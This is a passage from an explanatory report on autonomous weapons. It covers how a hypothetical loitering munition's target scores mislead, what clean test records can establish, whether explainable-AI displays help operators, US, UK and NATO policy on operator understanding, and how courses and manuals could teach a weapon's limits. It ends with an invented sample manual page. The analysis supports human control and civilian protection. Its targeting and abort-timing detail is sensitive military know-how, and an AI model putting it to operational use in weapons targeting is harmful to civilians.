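The gaps in the trials are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03, so the error is (960 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.10 + 990 × 0.03) ÷ 2,000, or about 0.03, which would please most engineers. Over the search area, however, vehicles with an average score of 0.97 are about as likely to be civilian as armoured. This is because the scores were calibrated for a place where half of the vehicles are armoured, and that assumption stays the same wherever the munition is used.

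The expected calibration error over the search area is only about 0.07. This is an average over all 1,010 vehicles, and about 970 of them have low scores, for which the gap between the score and the actual frequency of targets is small. Only 20 or so have scores high enough to cause a strike, so a low overall figure can hide a large error among them. A better measure is how often objects above the threshold were really targets in a place with a similar mix of traffic.

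### Confident errors on unfamiliar objects

The civilian vehicles discussed so far were of kinds that the developers had thought about. *Detecting What Matters*, a 2025 paper on self-driving cars, explains why other objects are a safety problem. It describes the usual practice of training a detector to sort objects into a list of classes fixed beforehand. In many such systems, the scores for the classes must add up to 1. If the list contains only tanks, troop carriers, cars and lorries, a combine harvester's whole score must be divided among those four. It may get a high score for "tank" merely because it looks even less like the other three. The score compares the classes on the list and does not measure whether the object belongs to any of them.

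Errors of this kind can look absurd to a person. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 presentation where an executive of a military sensor company said that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The demonstration video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

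Software can also miss an object entirely. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) paper that draws on crash reports from San Francisco, lists missed detections first among crash types. If a weapon's software were meant to hold fire when civilians are near a target, failing to detect them would remove that protection without any sign of error.

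One possible remedy is to add a second program that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Rainey and colleagues tested one on four of their radar networks. It compared the network's internal representation of each new image with those of the training images, and raised an alarm if the new image was further from its nearest neighbour than 99% of the training images were from theirs. It raised an alarm for every photograph of a small everyday object and every image of random noise, all of which were unrelated to the task.

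The alarm was much less informative with radar images of vehicles. It went off for 48% to 92% of the plain simulated images, depending on the network, although the networks identified 91% to 99% of those images correctly. It went off for only 16% to 32% of the real images from familiar angles, yet the networks were less accurate on them. On the images from the higher angle, the network that set off the alarm most often, for 96% of images, was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their alarm is not a good guide to whether a network can still perform its task.

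That conclusion is a little too harsh, because the alarm is somewhat informative. On real images from familiar angles, the weakest of the four networks was right 76% of the time when no alarm sounded and 52% of the time when one did. For the strongest network, the figures were 92% and 78%. But that still means the strongest network got 8% of the images wrong without raising an alarm. If a weapon has such an alarm, an operator has reason to call off a strike when it sounds, but can't take its silence as proof that the target was identified correctly. Making the munition abandon every flagged object would be safer still, but it would miss many targets.

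### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose testers present the example munition with 300 civilian vehicles, one at a time, and it attacks none of them. It might still attack about 1% of civilian vehicles, because at that rate the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%, but they could not claim a much lower limit. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n clean trials in a row is about 3 ÷ n, so getting it down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials.

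A rate of 1% produced the 49% in the earlier example, so a spotless record over 300 trials can't rule out a munition that would attack a civilian vehicle about half of the time over an area with heavy traffic. It does rule out much worse munitions, because one with a 5% rate would almost never get through 300 trials without a mistake. If the trials took place in fog, the third row of the table would therefore no longer be a worry for those kinds of vehicle.

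The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the vehicles are representative of those the munition will meet. Driving the same 10 lorries past it 30 times is closer to 10 trials than to 300, because a network that ignores a lorry once will probably ignore it again. Even 300 trials without an error on a dry range in June set no upper limit on the error rate in a snow-covered village.

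Testing is still useful, but a report that a system "passed all tests" doesn't support any particular conclusion. A commander can work out roughly what the results show if he or she knows the number of trials, the kinds of vehicle, the weather and the software version.

### What people can write down, and what nobody has found

A manual can cover some of the uncertainties described above, but not those nobody knows of. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that war makes it hard to collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data from development, and that autonomous systems will therefore fail in ways that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". These failures are known unknowns because people can be sure that some will happen but can't predict which.

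When UNIDIR (2021) announced the study, Holland Michel said that autonomous systems are unique among complex weapons because "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This seems too sweeping. Older weapons have also had faults that nobody foresaw, and many failures of autonomous weapons, such as those in fog, are easy to foresee. The claim would be more accurate if it covered only the failures that remain after careful testing.

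Popular Science uses two invented cases to show the difference between known and unknown errors. If tests show that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people and no test revealed this, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

The untested objects and conditions on the munition's trigger sheet fall between these two cases. The table lists what an operator can do in each situation.

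| State of knowledge | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have measured the weakness | Five times as many wrong matches in fog; excavators match | Check the forecast and recent pictures of the area; wait, redraw the area or choose another weapon |
| Testers have not tried the condition | Vehicles under snow; combine harvesters | Assume that the munition may fail; ask for trials, or keep it away |
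| Nobody has found the failure | None can be listed | Limit what the munition can reach and for how long; watch it; be ready to stop it |

Armed forces already rely on limits like those in the last row. Boulanin and colleagues report that all existing autonomous weapons operate within restrictions that people set on targets, place and time, and that some deactivate or destroy themselves if they end up outside them. They judged that, with the technology of 2020, these weapons could be used safely without direct supervision only where the surroundings were known in advance and highly predictable or controllable, the situation was unambiguous, and an adversary had no chance to use decoys or deception. People can set such restrictions without knowing how a weapon will fail. For example, an undiscovered tendency to misidentify harvesters does no harm in a place without them.

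Shrinking the search area is the simplest limit, but it works well only with good intelligence. If the operator cuts the area from 25 square kilometres to 5 at random, the numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles will fall in the same proportion, and about half of the matches will still be wrong. But if reconnaissance shows that all 10 armoured vehicles are in one corner of 5 square kilometres, along with 200 of the civilian ones, the operator can limit the search to that corner. The munition would then make 9.5 right matches and 2 wrong ones, raising the share of right matches from 49% to 83%. It would also no longer encounter the other 800 civilian vehicles, any of which might expose an unknown fault.

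Watching the munition is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it requires a working data link and enough time to step in. Human supervisors did not prevent American Patriot batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. An operator who can see the munition's camera picture may well notice that it is diving on a harvester, but will probably miss this if shown only a score of 0.97.

If a munition behaves unexpectedly, the operator should report it and stop using that type of munition in similar conditions until someone has found the cause. A rifle jam is usually a fault in that one rifle, but every munition with the same software version has the same network, so if one attacks a harvester, the others are likely to do so too.

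## How much must an operator understand, and do machine explanations help?

An operator can study the example munition's trigger sheet and test results without learning how its network turns a picture into a score. Whether that is enough depends on the standard of understanding required. Proposed standards range from fully understanding the software to knowing only how the weapon performed in trials, and each would rule out different weapons.

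### Three standards of understanding

The most demanding standard would require the operator to be able to follow the calculation from the pixels to the score. Almost nobody asks for this. Minor and colleagues do not expect users to understand every line of code, and point out that people talk over online platforms without knowing how these work inside. Even the munition's developers could not meet the standard, so it would rule out every weapon whose trigger depends on a neural network. It would probably rule out the Phalanx as well, because few of its operators could work through its radar software. Although the standard should protect civilians, it would allow an anti-vehicle mine, which anyone can understand but which will blow up a school bus.

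Article 36 sets a functional test, demanding that users can say in advance which external conditions will trigger the weapon. The Harpy passes because its user can name the radars in its library, while a weapon that rewrites its own target profile in flight fails. Whether the example munition passes depends on how strictly one reads the test. If the user must state a rule that covers new objects, "things that look like tanks" does not qualify, and nearly every learned profile fails. If a list of tested objects is enough, the munition passes wherever that list covers what is on the ground. Minor and colleagues would keep the treaty rule broad, basing it on what a human user can explain, and leave particular kinds of machine learning to later discussions.

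Under a purely behavioural standard, the operator must know how well the weapon performed in tests, in which conditions, and where its performance breaks down, but need not be able to explain the trigger. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood takes roughly this view in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). Wood argues that users can use a weapon ethically and lawfully if they know when it will work and when it won't, and act on that knowledge. The munition's operator would have to know its error rates in clear weather and in fog, that it has trouble with excavators, and that nobody has tried it over snow. The standard would rule out using the munition over snow, or using any weapon whose software has changed since its trials.

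| Weapon and setting | Full technical understanding | Functional test | Behavioural standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine with a known threshold | Pass | Pass | Pass, after ordinary trials |
| Harpy with a known library | Fail for most operators | Pass | Pass, after trials against similar radars |
| New weapon with a simple heat threshold and no field trials | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Example munition over a desert where testers tried every kind of object | Fail | Pass only on the lenient reading | Pass |
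| Example munition over a town | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless trials covered similar towns |
| Weapon that keeps learning in flight | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Meeting these standards does not make an attack lawful. The mine meets all of them, but its user may know that the next vehicle along the road will be a civilian bus.

The serious disagreement is over whether a good test record can replace an explanation of what triggers the weapon. As the desert and town examples show, that depends on what else is in the area. A sensible rule might accept either kind of knowledge, as long as the operator can say what the weapon will probably do to each kind of object likely to be in the search area. Under that rule, the example munition could be used only in well-surveyed places, unless someone can find out what its network responds to.

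### What explanations show, and how they mislead

Explainable AI (XAI) methods give people reasons for the outputs of opaque software. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) distinguishes local explanations of a single output from global explanations of the whole model. An operator watching one attack could use a local explanation, but deciding whether to launch requires something more global, which is much harder to produce.

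A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score. If the colour falls on the road beside a vehicle, something is probably wrong. Van Woerden and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the effects of snow and rain. But a heatmap shows only where the influential pixels are, not how the network used them. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which the heatmaps for identifying the same picture as a Siberian husky and as a transverse flute looked much alike. On the munition's display, colour on an excavator's tracks would look just as reassuring as colour on a tank's.

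Explanations by example show the training pictures that the network treats as most similar to the new one. An operator who sees a combine harvester matched with five pictures of dusty tanks might guess that the dust misled the network. But this method always shows the closest matches, even when none of them is close. Five pictures of tanks look like strong evidence of a tank, but they may appear only because the training data contained no harvesters.

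A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as "without the long tube at the front, the score would be 0.71". This is close to what Article 36 calls for, because it names an external condition. But many changes would usually alter the result, and the software presents only one or a few. An operator who concludes that objects without a long tube are safe is generalizing from one picture, and the system may still target an excavator with its arm folded.

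A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study, describes a popular method called LIME, which makes small alterations to an input, observes how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed. For one picture of a tank, the result might be:

score ≈ 0.20 + 0.45 × (tracks visible) + 0.20 × (hot engine at the rear) + 0.12 × (gun barrel visible)

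Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The full score is 0.97, and hiding the barrel would lower it to 0.85, below the threshold of 0.90. But the formula holds only for pictures similar to this one, and a picture of a tank in snow might give quite different weights. Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which LIME linked the word "is" to a review being genuine.

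Uncertainty displays show how unsure the software is but not why. Puscas imagines a screen that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks whether that is enough to attack and what the other 13% means. Such numbers can still help if they are low when the software is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation as the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one. When that chance was 10 percentage points higher, the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by about 2 points more.

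### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood doubts that explanations will do much for operators. The argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith, review their weapons, and set them to miss some real targets in order to avoid false ones. It then goes roughly like this:

1. Most autonomous weapons in service use little or no AI. A missile-defence gun responds mainly to the speed and heading of an incoming object. There is nothing opaque to explain, and the operator only needs to predict what the gun will do.
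2. Some opaque software works where targeting mistakes are unlikely anyway, as in a dogfight between fighter jets.
3. With other opaque weapons, nobody can know in advance exactly what they will do, but the same is true of soldiers on a mission. What matters is whether people can predict what the weapon will do in a given situation.
4. If nobody supervises the weapon, explanations have "zero value during deployments". A list, before launch, of every factor that might influence it would be too long to use or else incomplete.
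5. If someone does supervise it, a short explanation will omit subtle factors behind the decision, and a full one will take too long to read and may require the training of an engineer.
6. Explanations may breed false assurance. Commanders may come to believe that anyone who can read them can run the weapon, or that training on one system carries over to another, and "explainable" may become a box to tick.

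Wood would rather pair each system, or a small group of linked systems, with a handler who knows it closely, as armies do with assault dogs. A handler cannot look into the dog's mind but can predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist could. Explanations would mainly serve the engineers who design a weapon and look for the causes of its mistakes. Wood cites Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook for a fighter and shot down, killing 290 people. Wood blames failures of teamwork and communication rather than opaque software. The case is good evidence that explainability is not sufficient, but it does little to show that explanations are useless.

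The claim about simple weapons is fair for the Phalanx and the Harpy. But the dispute is mostly about weapons that use machine learning to recognize targets, and Wood accepts that more of these are coming.

A better reply is that explanations can reach operators indirectly. According to Salmanowitz, DARPA, the US military's research agency, expects operators to run a system in simulation, review its explanations, and then decide which tasks to give it. Nobody would need a list of every possible influence. If engineers found that the munition's network responded mainly to tracks, they could write "anything on tracks may match" in the manual, and an operator could then predict that a tracked harvester might match, even if nobody had tested one. Wood concedes that knowing why a weapon behaves as it does might help users learn its dos and don'ts faster. This seems more important than Wood allows,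 because it makes the distinction between what helps engineers and what helps operators less clear.

The comparison with dogs also has limits, because a handler can spend years with one dog, while the example munition flies once and explodes. Operators could practise with the same software in a simulator, but the differences between Rainey and colleagues' radar networks suggest that this familiarity may no longer help after an update.

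For supervised systems, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that displaying the factors behind each stage of a threat analysis lets users understand the situation quickly and take responsibility for their decisions. This is a claim about what good design could achieve, and Wood would presumably answer that users in a hurry will not study the factors. Wood's worry about false assurance is also a prediction about how people behave, so both claims need to be tested in experiments.

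### What experiments have found

DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) programme, whose first phase was due for assessment in November 2018, did much to draw attention to the field. DARPA wanted future soldiers to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI partners. A natural test of explanations is whether people make better decisions with them than without them.

It is hard to test fairly whether explanations help when the AI is more accurate than the person. If a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, anything that makes the person agree with the AI more often will raise the person's score, even a meaningless explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used AI advisers about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The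 explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

One reason may be that many explanations contain little that people cannot already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments on two tasks and found that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews. They barely helped people judge the sentiment of a text, because they added little useful information beyond what people were already using.

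The largest recent military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting support system. According to the main findings, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were reluctant to rely on the software, especially when collateral damage would be high, and explanations reduced this reluctance and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and more detailed information closed the gap.

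People can become more willing to approve a strike without becoming more accurate about the target. Closing the gap was an improvement if the participants' distrust was misplaced, but if the software's recommendations were poor, more detail made people readier to approve bad strikes. The finding about thoughtful evaluation is some evidence against Wood's fear of false assurance, but it isn't conclusive. The participants also judged individual strikes, which the operator of an autonomous weapon cannot do before launch.

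Civilian experiments measure accuracy more directly. Haag pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories, such as genuine and fake reviews. Each effect size below is the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. The last column gives the equivalent chance that a random person with AI advice and explanations outscores a random person from the comparison group, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

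| Comparison group | Studies | Effect size | 95% interval | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | All | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| AI advice without explanations | All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 53% |
| AI advice without explanations | Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51% |
| AI advice without explanations | High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 58% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice itself. Explanations add little on average, and in the most carefully run studies the gain could be zero. Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on features, examples or counterfactuals, so switching types is unlikely to solve the problem. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) fits this pattern, since participants in every group, including the one that received no explanations, beat an AI that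 was right 58% of the time.

Explanations help in some tasks, which an average across tasks can hide. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looking for defective electronic products and radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays were randomly given either an AI score or the same score with a heatmap. The heatmaps improved performance. An expert who knows where to look can check the spot and see the defect. An operator with sharp video might recognize an excavator in the same way, but if the vehicle is only 35 pixels long, there may be no more detail to see.

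The wording of an explanation can also do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations but lower among those given explanations that a language model had written to persuade. Wood's worry about false assurance looks well founded for persuasive explanations, and a manufacturer that wants users to trust its weapon has an incentive to write them.

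Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies. They compared a person and AI working together with whichever did better alone, a tougher test than Haag's. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse (effect size −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the effect size was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

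The result is still plausible, because people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong. In combat, an operator may not learn what a munition hit until days later, if ever. A simulator can show the correct answer immediately, which is a reason to introduce explanations in simulators first.

### When there are only seconds to decide

If the example munition dives at a vehicle from 1 kilometre away at 50 metres per second, an operator watching it has 20 seconds to call it off before it hits. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took to confirm or change a first choice after seeing an AI's suggestion. The baseline was about 4 seconds. Highlighting the important features multiplied that time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and a written explanation by 4.0. If operators behaved similarly, they would take nearly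 8 seconds with highlighting and 16 with text. The text would leave 4 seconds for the abort signal to arrive and the munition to turn away. At 100 metres per second, the munition would hit in 10 seconds, before an operator using the text had decided.

People also took about half as long when the AI's answer matched their first choice. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means they pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the machine have made the same mistake. An operator who has already mistaken a harvester for a tank is unlikely to spend long checking a heatmap that supports that identification.

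In the hotel-review experiment, time pressure also worsened the decisions of participants who had LIME explanations. They were less likely to drop a wrong answer when the AI's advice was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. Puscas warns that some explanation tools may add to an operator's workload in intense combat. For a supervisor with 20 seconds, a clear camera picture and a working abort button are probably more useful than any written explanation.

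### When nobody can read an explanation

An explanation cannot reach the operator once the munition has flown beyond its data link, so Wood is right about this part of the mission. Wood's later *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use autonomous systems to extend their own will. For a munition out of contact, that would require the operator to understand it before launch. The value of explanations during preparation then depends on whether they help people predict what the software will do later, when no explanations are available.

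Most of the experiments above did not test whether people could predict a model's answers. To keep studies comparable, Haag excluded 15 reports that did, and another 19 in which explanations did not appear during the task itself. The excluded designs are the closest to an operator's position at launch, so Haag's small average effect is a poor guide to how much explanations could help operators prepare.

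*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments on whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied the classifier using five pictures with explanations, then took a short test without them. Uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the answers than no explanations. A misleading heatmap in a training course could therefore make operators worse at predicting what a weapon will do, without anyone noticing until after launch.

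Better explanations may improve people's understanding and skill. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, finds that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that address the wrong answer a person is likely to have in mind (for a munition, why a target is a tank and not an excavator). These explanations improved people's skill at the task without reducing accuracy, but people still relied too heavily on the AI. An operator deciding whether to launch also needs to predict when the munition will confuse tanks with excavators, which is a somewhat different skill from telling them apart.

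Salmanowitz raises the possibility that a weapon could check its own explanation, with no human reading it, and attack only if the explanation met set criteria. The example munition might dive only if at least 80% of the heatmap's weight fell on the vehicle. This could prevent some strikes where the network was responding to the background, but it would not prevent the strike on the excavator, because a heatmap concentrated on its tracks would satisfy the rule. The check would also become part of the trigger, so testers would have to measure how many right and wrong strikes it blocked, and the operator would have to know about it.

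Research on explanations for military object detection is still under way. The doctoral project *From transparency to trust* includes a method for analysing how software that combines infrared and ordinary cameras, like the example munition's, depends on each. Engineers could summarise such a result in one line on the trigger sheet. An operator who knew that the munition relied almost wholly on heat after dusk could predict, without looking at a heatmap, that it might miss a tank with a cold engine and attack a warm excavator.

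## How are training and manuals meant to teach this?

Once the example munition is out of contact, its operator can rely only on what courses and manuals taught beforehand. Governments have published general rules about what this teaching must achieve, but very little about what a course or manual should contain.

### What national rules require

The most detailed published rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which binds the whole Department, including the armed services and combatant commands. Because it is internal policy rather than a statute, the Department can rewrite it. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.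 Because the directive covers both kinds of weapon, this disagreement matters less for training than for deciding which weapons need senior officials' approval.

The directive requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could comply even if only trained operators understood it, so a lot depends on the training.

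The heads of the services must certify that their operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. If a weapon needs senior approval, officials check before it enters service that this training exists and is in use. Commanders in the field must then use the weapon in a way consistent with its testing and its operators' training. Launching the example munition over snow, where nobody has tried it, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

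These duties are fairly demanding as written, but the directive doesn't set a length for courses, define "periodically", or specify what an operator must be able to do to pass. A service could therefore probably certify someone who had only attended a lecture.

The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this wording was new and connects it with the rise of deep learning since 2012. But the relevant personnel might be engineers rather than the people who launch the weapon. A smaller change is that feedback on the system's status, which had to be "traceable" in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), must now be "transparent". This seems to move the emphasis from a record people can follow to a display they can understand, although the change may be only stylistic.

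Puscas warns that designers who are asked for clear interfaces may think they are being asked for simple ones. Many specialists think a simplified display only hides the complexity. A green light labelled "target confirmed" is easy to understand, but it would not show the munition's operator the fog, or that the score had only just passed the threshold.

The directive's future is uncertain. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Human Rights Watch is right to say "apparently", because the White House still treated the directive as current policy five months later. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports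 that a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and a new text may already have replaced the 2023 one. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked the defence secretary what would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Gallego (2026) also raised the possibility that the revision would make commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

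Congress could put some of these duties into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, in June 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. Much of it copies the directive, but it would also require interfaces to show the quality and sufficiency of the data the weapon relies on, in real time or near real time. Tests would have to include a realistic civilian presence, which would help testers measure wrong matches as well as detections. The Pentagon would also have to describe its operator training to Congress every six months.

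The bill would also replace the directive's periodic review of training with a quarterly one, but its wording is unclear. One clause seems to require operators and commanders to review the material every quarter, while another could mean that the Department must update it that often. Rereading an outdated manual every quarter would help operators very little. The bill would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells from its training rules, as long as nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury.

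*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a broader defence bill was further along, with the Senate's armed services committee approving it on 10 June. Its provisions emphasise human judgement while endorsing autonomous weapons, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* finds that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

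The British rules are less specific about weapons. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers all military AI. Under its principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do this. NATO's members adopted a principle of explainability and traceability in October 2021, which calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent but doesn't specify to whom.

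| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | The Department of Defense, including the armed services |
| US Senate bill S.4697 | Proposal | Nobody yet; as law, the Department of Defense |
| UK JSP 936 | Internal direction | The Ministry of Defence and the armed forces |
| NATO's principle | Political commitment | No one in law; NATO and its members have promised to follow it |

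The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, treats the American, British and NATO formulas as three policies based on the same body of law. The American AI principles call for an "appropriate understanding", the British principle for people to understand systems "appropriately", and the NATO principle for applications that are "appropriately" understandable. None specifies how much understanding is enough, so course designers have to decide that for each weapon.

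### What a course would need to cover

States already have a general duty to instruct their forces in the law of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose a treaty with a more specific one. Its section on training would oblige states to make users and decision-makers aware of the limits of autonomous targeting. Another section would require designers to give operators understandable information about how the machine processes data and the reasons for what it is about to do.

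Amoroso and Tamburrini do not argue that training justifies more autonomy. They propose that a person should normally choose each target, with exceptions only by international agreement. They count loitering and learned decision-making as reasons for closer control, and they reject weapons that attack without any human involvement after activation. They would therefore oppose using the example munition while it is out of contact with its operator, however well trained that operator is.

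Instructors who disagree with them can still use their method of writing "if-then" rules that link the mission, the place and the weapon's way of operating to a required level of human control. An instructor could teach the munition's operators a rule such as "if there is a building site in the search area, approve every dive yourself", and then easily test whether they apply it.

Puscas says operators need a good mental model of the machine, meaning a working idea of what it will do. This should include which functions are autonomous, how the system's behaviour changes from one environment to another, and where the system is weakest or most uncertain. Operators also tend to carry over habits from older equipment. Someone who has flown piloted drones is used to choosing a target by pointing the camera at it. The example munition's camera also moves around and settles on vehicles, but without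 anyone pointing it.

Training should include a separate drill on confusion between modes. Puscas describes research on self-driving cars in which crashes occurred around the transition between partial and high automation, when drivers thought the car was doing more than it was. Weapon operators could instead assume the weapon was doing less than it was. If the example munition had one mode that required approval and another that didn't, an operator might wait for an approval request that would never appear.

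Trainees also have to see the weapon fail, and ordinary practice may not show them a failure. Over an area with 10 armoured and 100 civilian vehicles in clear weather, about 90.5% of the munition's matches are right. A trainee who runs 10 simulated searches there therefore has about a 37% chance (0.905^10) of seeing no wrong dives. Instructors need to insert failures deliberately and then tell trainees how common they really are, so that trainees don't overestimate the failure rate.

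A simulator is the safest place to teach this, but it reflects what its builders know. If they do not know that bulldozers trigger the munition, a simulated bulldozer may never do so. Running the weapon's real software on recorded footage avoids part of the problem. Live trials add conditions that simulators often omit or oversimplify, such as smoke, a failing data link and delayed images.

Commanders and legal advisers also need instruction, because an operator may have no say in where the munition goes. The invented exercises below show how the teaching could differ.

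| Learner | What the learner must be able to do | Exercise with the example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Recognise the mode and a wrong dive, and abort in time | Watch 20 recorded dives, 5 of them at excavators or burnt-out tanks, and lose the data link during 2 |
| Commander | Judge whether a place suits the weapon | Choose among three search areas using traffic counts and forecasts, then see simulated results |
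| Legal adviser | Relate test results to the rules on attacks | Notice that a trial report on fog covers only tanks |
| Technician | Confirm which software and target profile are loaded | Find the one munition in a batch that doesn't match its manual |

UNIDIR's 2026 field manual offers ready-made material for commanders and lawyers. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a catalogue of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions that guide the reader through the law. UNIDIR held four 90-minute workshops on such scenarios for diplomats during the August and September 2026 talks. The manual is meant to help states with legal analysis and doesn't explain how a particular weapon behaves, but instructors could combine its method with a weapon's test results.

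For instance, a class could discuss a scenario in which intelligence staff report enemy tanks in a wood beside a village at harvest time. The village market opens in 20 minutes, and the munition can search for 30 minutes. Students could discuss what else in the area might match the target profile, what will change after launch, and what they would have to find out before launching. A good answer would mention that the munition could still be searching when the market opens, and that nobody has tested it against combine harvesters.

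### A sample manual page

An operator about to launch has no time to read a test report, so this invented page for the example munition gives the most important facts as instructions.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2. Compare this with the launch screen. If the numbers differ, do not launch. |
| Triggers | The munition dives on the first object that scores 0.90 or more. In trials these included three types of enemy tank and two types of tracked troop carrier, moving or parked, by day or night. |
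| Known false matches | Tracked excavators; bulldozers; armoured ambulances; tanks still hot after burning out; friendly tanks of the same types. |
| Sensor limits | Fog and heavy rain weaken both cameras. The thermal camera may miss tanks that have cooled overnight, works poorly around dawn and dusk, and may not show ambulance markings. |
| Tested conditions | Dry open country in summer. Clear weather: 950 of 1,000 armoured and 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles matched. Fog: 160 of 200 armoured and 10 of 200 civilian vehicles matched. No car, bus or wheeled lorry matched. |
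| Untested conditions | Snow; towns; combine harvesters; vehicles on trailers. Expect wrong dives. |
| Do not launch | In untested conditions; where ambulances or friendly tanks may enter the area; if there are more than 10 civilian vehicles for each armoured one in clear weather, or more than 1 in fog. |
| When to abort | Abort if you cannot recognise an enemy armoured vehicle, if civilians are close to it, or if the picture freezes. In a dive from 1 kilometre you have 16 seconds. |
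| After an abort | The munition resumes its search and may dive on the same object again. If it does, end the mission. |
| If the data link fails | The munition continues its search and you cannot abort. Do not launch unless the commander has accepted this. |

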